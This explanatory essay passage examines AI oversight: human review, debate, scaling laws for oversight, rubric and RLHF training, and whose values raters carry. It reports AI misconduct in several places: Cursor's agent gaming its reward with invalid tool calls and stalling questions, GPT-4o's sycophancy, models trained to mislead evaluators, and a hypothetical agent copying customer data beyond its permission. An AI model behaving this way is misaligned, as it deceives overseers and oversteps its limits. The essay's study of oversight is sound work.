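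CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms and seem to have found few of the bugs it missed.

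*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. On the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, however, a majority vote of several people was more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

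Jain and colleagues then gave people nine kinds of AI help with such difficult sentences. Only one kind, showing search results and quotations from sources without a verdict, significantly improved their overall accuracy. On sentences where the AI's own verdict was right, this help raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and where the verdict was wrong, it did no detectable harm. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided reviewers when it was wrong. When people checked the difficult sentences using only the search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

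In a later round, the quotations no longer helped people with the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. These people came from the same pool but had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. An employer who introduces such a tool should therefore test it again once the staff get better at the work.

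Other studies also find that people defer to AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one kind of AI help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right but did not significantly raise it on questions the AI got wrong. People who saw a wrong AI answer adopted it more than half the time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead a reviewer to defer every time, which would remove the benefit of having a reviewer. Summaries aren't a dependable remedy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people missed small but consequential errors when they read an agent's steps with summaries in between.

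Software developers often ignore AI reviewers. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments from people led to a change in the code, while the rate for valid comments from AI tools ranged from 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, significantly less than the share they adopted from people. Developers may have been right not to adopt some of the AI suggestions, since the ones they did adopt added more complexity to the code than people's suggestions did.

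Effort may explain part of the contrast. A fact-checker can finish a case by agreeing with the AI's verdict, but a developer who agrees with a comment has to change the code. If so, our programmer is likely to accept an AI reviewer's "looks fine" too easily and its warnings too rarely.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

AI help is useful only if the reviewer can judge it, which becomes harder as systems become more capable than their overseers. Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise more capable systems. The problem already arises in ordinary use, because a classifier such as the one in auto mode may run on a less capable model than the agent it checks.

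In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw in an argument herself will recognise it once the opponent points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate between AIs helps people judge statements about obscure scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Human judges chose a statement before and after reading one debate, and the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions, and accuracy didn't improve.

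The result supports debate as a way to correct mistaken beliefs, but the judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and about two in five were still wrong after the debate. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best human result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate helped AI judges much less consistently. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve results. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate, but for the narrower task of scoring a stronger model's answers during training.

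Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grows (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025). They measured capability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of 11. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side acted as overseer and the other tried to defeat it. From the results, they estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher.

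| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In all four games, the estimated success rate fell further against even stronger systems.

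These estimates already account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each step is easier than checking a much stronger model directly, but every step has to succeed. Four steps that each work 90% of the time will all succeed only 66% of the time.

Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates from lines fitted to the game results, rather than by running such a chain. The games were also simple, and the models were told to play the adversary. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real systems. The differences between games may be more useful. In debate, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were hardly any better at misleading them, so a company can improve its chances of effective oversight by choosing a form that favours the overseer.

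### Relief for reviewers or misplaced trust?

Garcia thinks that for ordinary organisations, overwhelmed reviewers are a bigger threat than sophisticated attacks by agents. He is building agents that sort through other agents' output, pick out what a person should look at, and suggest whom to call or what to ask. A developer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues similarly argues that a team with too many changes to review must either add an automated first pass or accept that "human review becomes performative". On this view, automation leaves people time for the decisions that need them. The users in Vorwerck's article still make some of these decisions themselves. One reviews each comment before it goes to a colleague on another team, and another has set auto mode not to approve messages to people.

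The opposing view is that this only moves the unchecked trust from the agent to its checker. A tired reviewer's lapse affects one project, but a classifier's blind spot recurs in every session that depends on it. Finding the blind spot also takes people. Anthropic's 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. They exclude overreach that went unnoticed, so the real miss rate could be higher than 17%. As fewer people read what agents do, fewer known cases of overreach will come from their refusals.

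The programmer also cannot easily make up for the classifier's misses by reviewing the calls it allowed. At the rates above, only two of about 2,380 allowed calls would be harmful, or one in 1,200, compared with one in 200 before screening. Research on rare targets suggests that she would be even more likely to overlook harmful calls at this lower rate.

For recognisably dangerous commands, the evidence still favours the classifier over the approvals people actually give. People then have to trust the classifier, but it is easier to test than human approval, because a company can run it on thousands of planted cases overnight and repeat the test after every change. The test is more convincing if outsiders design it, but most of the figures on auto mode come from Anthropic.

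Even a better classifier would lack information about what the programmer would have agreed to, unless someone had provided it. She can provide some of this before one o'clock by stating what her agents may and may not do to customer records. Claude Code also lets an organisation add rules that the classifier must never override, even at a user's request. A rule against deleting customer accounts would apply to all ten agents, and the classifier would no longer have to determine whether "tidy up the database" permitted deleting them.

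## How do overseers' judgements shape what agents do?

A firm can forbid its agents to delete customer accounts if somebody thinks of it in time, but agents also do things that nobody has considered. One of the programmer's ten agents is building a page that recommends products, and the sales team wants to see it at five o'clock. The firm has no realistic test data, so the agent copies 4,000 customers' order histories onto the demonstration site and finishes the page at 4:40. Nobody at the firm has decided whether agents may use customers' orders this way.

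The programmer thinks it is acceptable, because only the sales team will see the page and the agent left out names and addresses. Her judgement can influence what agents do through her approval of this one action, a standing permission, a written rule, a standard for grading finished tasks, or a rating that a developer uses in training. Some of these affect far more agents than others, and most of them leave out her reasons.

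### Approvals, permissions and written rules

If the agent asks before copying the orders and she approves, her answer applies only to that request. The other nine agents get no record of it, and she may face the same question tomorrow. A refusal isn't much more informative unless she explains it. After a bare "no", the agent may look for another way to copy the orders, whereas "make up some orders instead" gives it an acceptable alternative.

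A standing permission saves her from answering again and can cover all ten agents. But it specifies a command without the circumstances that made it acceptable. A second agent could use the same permission to put the orders on a page the public can open, unless another check, such as auto mode's classifier, stopped it.

An overseer can preserve her reasons by writing a rule, such as one that lets agents use customers' orders in internal demonstrations if they remove names and addresses. Colleagues can read the rule and object to it, which they can't do when she only clicks to approve or reject an action. An agent still has to interpret the rule, for instance by deciding whether a demonstration counts as internal when the sales team invites a possible buyer.

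AI developers write rules of this kind for everyone who uses their models. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in details missing from their instructions while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This doesn't settle the programmer's case, because copying the orders could count as filling in a missing detail or as a side effect that the agent should have avoided.

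Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes it as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Principles cover more unforeseen cases than rules do, but they leave more to whoever applies them, which is often Claude. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write example conversations and rank possible responses, which can then help train later models. Anthropic's judgements therefore reach those models partly through Claude's interpretation of the text.

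### Standards for grading finished tasks

Developers also train models by having them attempt tasks and scoring the results. When a task has no single right answer, they can give an automated grader a list of criteria, known as a rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out a simple version, in which a language model marks each criterion as pass or fail and the score is the share that pass:

Score = criteria passed / all criteria

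A developer might use the recommendation page as a training task with six criteria. Five concern how well the page works, and the sixth is that it is ready by five o'clock. An agent that copies real orders and finishes at 4:40 scores 6/6, while one that invents test orders and finishes at 5:20 scores 5/6. Training therefore favours copying, although nobody judged copying acceptable.

The developer could add a seventh criterion, that the agent uses no real customer data. Both agents would then score 6/7, so a possible breach of privacy would count the same as being 20 minutes late. Weighting the criteria can correct this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies the method to medical and scientific questions and gives each criterion a label such as "Essential" or "Optional". Language models wrote those rubrics from reference answers, so most of the human judgement was in the answers.

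In *Autorubric* (2026), experts chose about seven criteria for each task. A short training run raised the number of responses that met every criterion from 21 to 30 out of 81. The automated grading cost about $12, far less than paying people to read the responses, which is part of the method's appeal. A check with a different grader was inconclusive, so some of the gain may be specific to the original grader.

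The choice of grader can matter even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with five different graders in turn, and the results varied substantially. Averaging the graders' scores did no better than using the best single grader. A method that gave more weight to confident graders and left out responses on which graders strongly disagreed did better than any single grader. Leaving out disputed responses makes the training signal cleaner, but it may remove cases like the copied orders, where a decision is most needed.

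*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews other weaknesses of automated graders, including that they tend to favour longer answers and their own output. Writing down the principles makes it clearer where a standard comes from, but the result still depends on the principles and the grader that applies them.

A standard can also reward something that the people who set it never considered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to the training of a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The reward for that style tended to give higher scores to responses with these words. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the words also became more common in responses generated without the personality. OpenAI then found many examples of them in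 data used to train a later model, GPT-5.5.

People noticed the word "goblin" because it is odd and appeared in text that users read. If a grading standard had instead encouraged agents to borrow customer data whenever a deadline was close, the finished work might have looked normal.

### Training from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to give either one a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters make many such comparisons and a developer uses them to build a reward model, which gives every outcome a score r. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers outcome A to outcome B:

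P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a rater chooses outcome A over outcome B is 50% when their scores are equal, and about 75% when A's score is 1.1 higher. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The reward model can then score outcomes that nobody has rated, and the developer trains the AI system to produce outcomes with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

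Suppose page A has real orders and was finished at 4:40, while page B has invented orders and was finished at 5:20. If seven of ten raters prefer A, the formula puts its score about 0.85 above B's, and training pushes the agent towards copying real orders. This process loses several pieces of information.

A recorded preference doesn't include the reason for the choice. Some of the seven may have cared only about the deadline, while others may have agreed with the programmer that the copying was harmless without names, but they all recorded the same preference. The reward model could separate the effect of punctuality from that of using real data only if other comparisons varied one without the other.

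The score also reflects how often people choose A, but not how strongly they feel about the choice. If the three who preferred B did so because A appalled them, their votes count no more than if they had found B's layout slightly nicer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that developers may also reduce several raters' votes to a single yes or no, which makes a seven-to-three vote look the same as a unanimous one.

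The most serious loss may be the information the raters never saw. If they looked only at the two finished pages, they couldn't tell where the orders came from. *When Your AIs Deceive You* discusses cases in which an AI system led people to think things were better than they were, so they gave the system more positive feedback than it deserved. In most of these cases, people could observe only part of what had happened.

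The question raters are asked also matters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence about something such as whether a claim is true, or have some authority to decide how the system should behave. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first role, but it would be of little use here because the firm has no policy on using orders in demonstrations. Asking whether agents should be allowed to use orders this way would let the raters decide, but the developer would then need a reason to accept their answer. The section "Whose values do these judgements carry?" covers who the raters are and how they differ.

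### Users as raters

Some companies use people's ordinary reactions instead of asking for ratings. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding tool that records a success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and a failure if she makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass. These records serve directly as the reward, with no reward model.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a larger system at Cursor, whose coding agent Composer learns from how users respond to it. Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious faults. The company reported modest gains in one comparison, in which the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages.

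Cursor also found the agent exploiting gaps in the scoring. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

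Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they need the work done. This is plausible when users see the code fail, but an edit can also stay in a program just because nobody has read it. The copied orders would probably have counted in the agent's favour, since the page worked and the programmer had no reason to complain.

They also expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since users will judge a complete result. That seems optimistic when the harm comes from how the agent reached the result, as with the copied orders.

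### What training learns from a tired overseer

Once approvals become training data, an overseer's tiredness can affect agents' later actions as well as the ones she is reviewing. The table compares two imaginary overseers. The tired one stops 14% of bad outcomes, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands.

| | Alert overseer | Tired overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes approved | 98% | 98% |
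| Bad outcomes approved | 20% | 86% |
| How much likelier approval is for a good outcome | 4.9 times | 1.14 times |
| Share of approved outcomes that are bad, if half of all outcomes are bad | 17% | 47% |

If an agent gets one point for each approval, good work scores an average of 0.78 points more than bad work under the alert overseer, but only 0.12 more under the tired one. Under the tired overseer, bad work could therefore outscore good work with a small boost from something other than quality. For example, adding a confident summary to bad work would be enough if it raised the tired overseer's approval rate from 86% to 99% and the good work had no such summary. For the alert overseer, the summary would have to raise the approval rate from 20% to more than 98%.

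Collecting more approvals helps only if people's lapses are unrelated and cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging does not remove a shift in the same direction, even if each rater judges independently. If half of all approvals came from tired overseers like the one in the table, people would appear in the data to accept 53% of bad outcomes, however many took part. Their concern is raters under stressful or distressing conditions, and they present the shift as a hypothesis to test, without direct evidence that it has affected any model.

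Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi take the argument a step further and propose a feedback loop:

1. A tired overseer approves work quickly, for example because the agent's explanation is fluent.
2. The developer treats her approvals as evidence of success and trains the agent on them.
3. The agent learns to produce whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
4. These make careful checking less likely, so her next approvals are even less informative.

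This loop can arise without anyone intending it, if the developer rewards approval when the real aim is carefully checked work. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and it remains a hypothesis. The earlier research on attention supports its starting point, and at least one company, Cursor, trains an agent on users' reactions. It is still unknown whether such training teaches agents to exploit weaknesses in people's checking, and whether the resulting work makes people check less.

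### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

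OpenAI's usual checks before release didn't stop the update. It had no test specifically for excessive agreement, and the results of its other tests generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the training because users' approval had also helped to train the model.

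This case is good evidence that training on approval can change a model in ways its developer doesn't want. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The account doesn't mention tired users, and people can enjoy flattery when they are alert, so the case doesn't show that fatigue played a part or that the new model made people judge less carefully.

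OpenAI also caught the problem quickly. It completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on the Sunday and began to withdraw the release fully on the Monday, partly in response to user feedback. Users can easily recognise excessive praise in a reply. They would have been much less likely to notice, and so complain, if an agent had learned to leave awkward details out of its reports.

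### Experiments on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories, using two reward models, and to write programs. To imitate a hurried reviewer, they rewarded any program that passed two easy tests. People with relevant experience then judged answers and programs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

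| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more correct, but evaluators approved them more often. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed every test the evaluators devised. If these results hold in general, training can produce models that mislead careful evaluators as well as tired ones.

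In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the original paper's reported effect to major bugs. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the training software cut each story to 482 tokens (short pieces of text), although the average story had about 5,000. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't know the right answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded right.

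Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings, using the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. The answers became more accurate as the reward rose. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy was lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

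Wen and colleagues reply that shortening texts is common in training, and that real reviewers often lack the time to check a long source. The second point fits the programmer fairly well when she reads ten summaries at five o'clock. But her agents have usually read the files they summarise, while the model in the experiment was not given most of the story, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training. The repeat of the experiment suggests that a system has less to gain from misleading its grader when both can see the evidence.

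Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they think this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. Training can clearly favour what people like over what is good for them, but there is still no direct evidence that overseers' fatigue affects training in ways that cause more fatigue.

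Researchers could test the loop directly by training two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested overseers and the other on approvals from tired ones. A new group of rested people would then check both agents' work without knowing which agent had done it. If they accepted more bad outcomes from the agent trained by tired overseers, that would support the loop's central step. A second round of training on the new group's approvals could show whether the effect grows.

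Developers can reduce the risk without waiting for the result. Training an agent mainly on tests or written rubrics makes it less exposed to overseers' fatigue, although people still have to notice what the rubric leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. They would also accept approvals as a training signal only if somebody audits them against an independent measure of how well people are checking. Planted errors could provide that measure. If overseers missed most of the errors planted one afternoon, the developer could leave that afternoon's approvals out of the training data.

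## Whose values do these judgements carry?

The programmer thought it was acceptable for her agent to copy 4,000 customers' order histories onto a demonstration page. Nobody asked the customers, who may have disagreed. Most of the judgements that reach agents come from four groups: raters whom developers pay to compare outputs, company staff who write the rules, users who approve actions, and managers who set targets.

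### Who judges, and who is missing

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the raters behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from people's comparisons of answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants took tests that partly measured how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which text was sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cut-off at 75%. This favoured people who already judged much as the researchers did. Even so, the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so it usually couldn't tell when another would have disagreed. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

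An earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), surveyed 21 of its raters and found that they were more likely to be White and American. It recommends that developers include members of the groups a model will affect.

The researchers' own values also shaped InstructGPT. They wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed the instructions could therefore rank the same two answers differently at each stage.

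Users who approve an agent's actions know more about the job than a contractor does, but they also want it finished. Managers may never look at an action, but if they set a target of twice as many merged pull requests, they give every reviewer a reason to refuse less often, even though the target doesn't set a standard for acceptable risk.

Much of the harm can fall on people outside all four groups, such as the customer whose orders an agent copies, the stranger who receives its email, or the colleague who has to repair a shared database. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged this gap, saying they did not claim that they, their contractors or their customers were the right source of preferences.

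### How often people disagree about agents' actions

Most research on raters concerns chatbots' answers, but a few recent studies asked people to judge agents' actions. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer-science students label 156 scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The students could let the agent act, make it ask permission, make it ask for a missing fact, or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios and two of the three agreed on 70. On the other seven, each chose a different response.

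In twelve pairs of scenarios, the students voted on whether to let an agent take an action that its user had requested in one version but not in the other. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting. The user asked for the move in the first version, but only for a list of calendar conflicts in the second. The share of votes for letting the agent act fell from 81% when the action was requested to 53% when it wasn't. The students were therefore almost evenly split on whether an agent may take a harmless step that nobody asked for. They had similar training, and a more varied group would probably disagree more.

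Writing a policy doesn't remove the disagreement. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people reviewed records of 120 cases in which an agent handled a customer's request. They judged whether the agent had dealt with the request correctly, whether it had followed the company's policy, and whether it had been right to change or not change a record. They disagreed on at least one of these questions in 62 cases, and on 80 of the 360 judgements. They found it comparatively hard to agree about the policy, although both had read the same document. The researchers chose some of the cases because automated evaluators had disagreed about them, so people would probably disagree less often on ordinary work.

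Some researchers remove disputed cases from their tests. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for agents, had three people label each sample and dropped eight, four because the situation was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. This makes sense for a test that needs clear answers, but developers who use such a test don't learn from it how an agent behaves when reasonable people disagree.

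These are small studies, and none of them asked the people whom the actions would affect.

### Error, information and values

Suppose ten people judge the copied orders and seven approve. This split could have three causes, and asking more people would remedy only one of them.

| Why people disagree | Example | Would more raters help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Three people misread the web address and think the page is public | Yes, if people's mistakes are unrelated | More time or a clearer display |
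| Different information | Only three people know that the firm promised to use orders for delivery alone | No, if most people still don't know | Telling everyone and asking again |
| Different values | Everyone knows the same facts, but three people care more about privacy than about the deadline | No | Deciding whose standard applies |

Combining several people's judgements works well when their errors are unrelated. If each person is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three people is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 99%. When people differ in their values, asking more of them gives a more precise estimate of how many hold each view. If 30% of a large group object to the copying, that doesn't show that they are mistaken. A developer who records only the majority's answer treats their objections as accidental errors.

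Researchers can sometimes separate facts from values by asking about each separately. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people read 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences written out. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a choice would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92), but much less on which action was preferable (kappa 0.32 to 0.36). More information about the consequences would probably not have reduced that disagreement much.

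Not every split vote reflects a moral conflict, though. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of chatbot answers, each with several raters per pair. Raters clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. In samples of these cases, the length of the answer played a part in about four in ten. For example, two answers to the question of whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. An unclear request played a part in about one in five, and faults in the answers, which some raters may have missed, played a part in 14% of one sample and 24% of the other. Most of these disagreements were about taste, and a developer could settle many of them by letting users choose a shorter answer.

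Reward models trained in the usual way don't make these distinctions. When raters disagreed about a pair of answers, the models in the study favoured one answer about as strongly as when raters agreed. This happened even when the researchers trained them on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice.

### Changing the raters changes the result

If people's values differ, the choice of raters affects which behaviour is rated highest. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants talked to chatbots about subjects of their choice, many of them controversial, and rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.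 Some of these differences may be due to chance, since rankings also varied considerably between random groups of 100 people.

The researchers then simulated letting groups from the US sample pick the model they rated highest on average, and calculated how well each choice suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. A hundred men made worse choices for the whole sample than a hundred people drawn from all of it. When a hundred white people chose, the average result for the whole sample was slightly better than when a representative hundred chose, but the result for non-white people was worse.

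No model was the first choice of a majority, and even the most popular one had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown beside three others. The data are from late 2023, and the participants were English-speaking online workers who were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Better models have since replaced the ones tested, but they are unlikely to have made people's values more alike.

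Even a diverse group of raters can only choose from the answers it is shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and individual autonomy or economic security. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and autonomy. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

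This matters for training because developers usually have a model write the answers that raters compare. Only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one that reflected traditional values. In the other sets, raters who would have preferred such an answer could not choose one. When the researchers asked a model for four answers with diverse values, 60% of the sets included one. A developer who wants to know what people think of the copied orders must likewise include a page with invented orders among the options.

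### How pooled comparisons become a vote

Training on comparisons from many people amounts to holding an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the usual reward model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each option any score.

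Suppose a developer asks 100 people to rank three versions of the recommendation page. Version A uses real orders and is ready at 4:40. Version B uses invented orders and is ready at 5:20. Version C also uses invented orders, but isn't ready until the next morning. Sixty people care mainly about speed and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 object to using real orders and rank them B, C, A.

| Version | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
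|---|---|---|---|
| A: real orders, 4:40 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B: invented orders, 5:20 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C: invented orders, next morning | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins by 140 points to 120, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. B also has the higher average win rate in the comparisons. A wins 60% against both B and C, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model gives each version a single score, so it can't reproduce the percentages for all three pairs. The best fit puts B's score about 0.3 above A's, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

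Whoever picks the options can change the outcome without meaning to. B wins only because C is on the list. If the developer had shown people just A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40, and training would have favoured copying customers' orders. Many people would still think B is the right choice, since nobody ranks it last and it respects the 40 people's objection.

Voters can change the result too. If 21 of the 60 people falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would lose 21 points and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A contractor paid by the hour may have little reason to do this, but a business whose products an agent recommends might have more.

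Borda count can also leave a minority badly off. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 users in 100 find the information a slight nuisance and lose one unit of benefit each, while the other 20 gain 50 units each. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 920 units, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

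Pooling people's judgements ranks the options by average benefit when those judgements differ only through unrelated errors, meaning random noise of the same kind for every option. When people differ in what they value, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many are collected. The developer could ask people how strongly they feel, but people who exaggerate would then get more influence.

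### Whose standard should an agent follow?

One answer is that an agent should do what its user wants. The programmer knows the job, can explain what she meant, and has to live with the result. But *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) shows that this could mean following, among other things, her instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, or her interests. Her instruction was to have a page by five o'clock. She presumably also intended to stay out of trouble, and an agent that knew this might have invented the orders. Even a perfect reading of her wishes would leave out the customers, so following the user works best when she bears most of the risk.

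Written principles can protect people who aren't present when a decision is made, and AI models seem good at following clear ones. When Pochampally gave three models explicit rules, they made the right decision in at least 97% of cases, after allowing for how often each answer was correct. Cases that the rules don't settle are harder. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that somebody always has to interpret a general principle, and cites evidence that principles conflict or give no guidance in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training. "Respect privacy" and "finish on time" conflict in the case of the copied orders. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters who have to interpret principles to judges, and objects that nobody scrutinises how they use their discretion. A company may then claim that its model follows published principles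 when much of the model's behaviour comes from raters' unrecorded choices between them.

A company could also ask the public to help write the principles. Anthropic tried this for a language model in 2023, in a project called *Collective Constitutional AI*. PRISM's participants wrote their own instructions for an AI model, often asking it to be accurate and professional and to avoid harm. Meta's researchers have since released Community Alignment, a collection of more than 233,000 comparisons by people in the five countries they surveyed. Raters explained 44% of their choices in their own words, which records some of the reasons that a comparison alone leaves out. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) similarly aims to learn principles from people's reasons and values.

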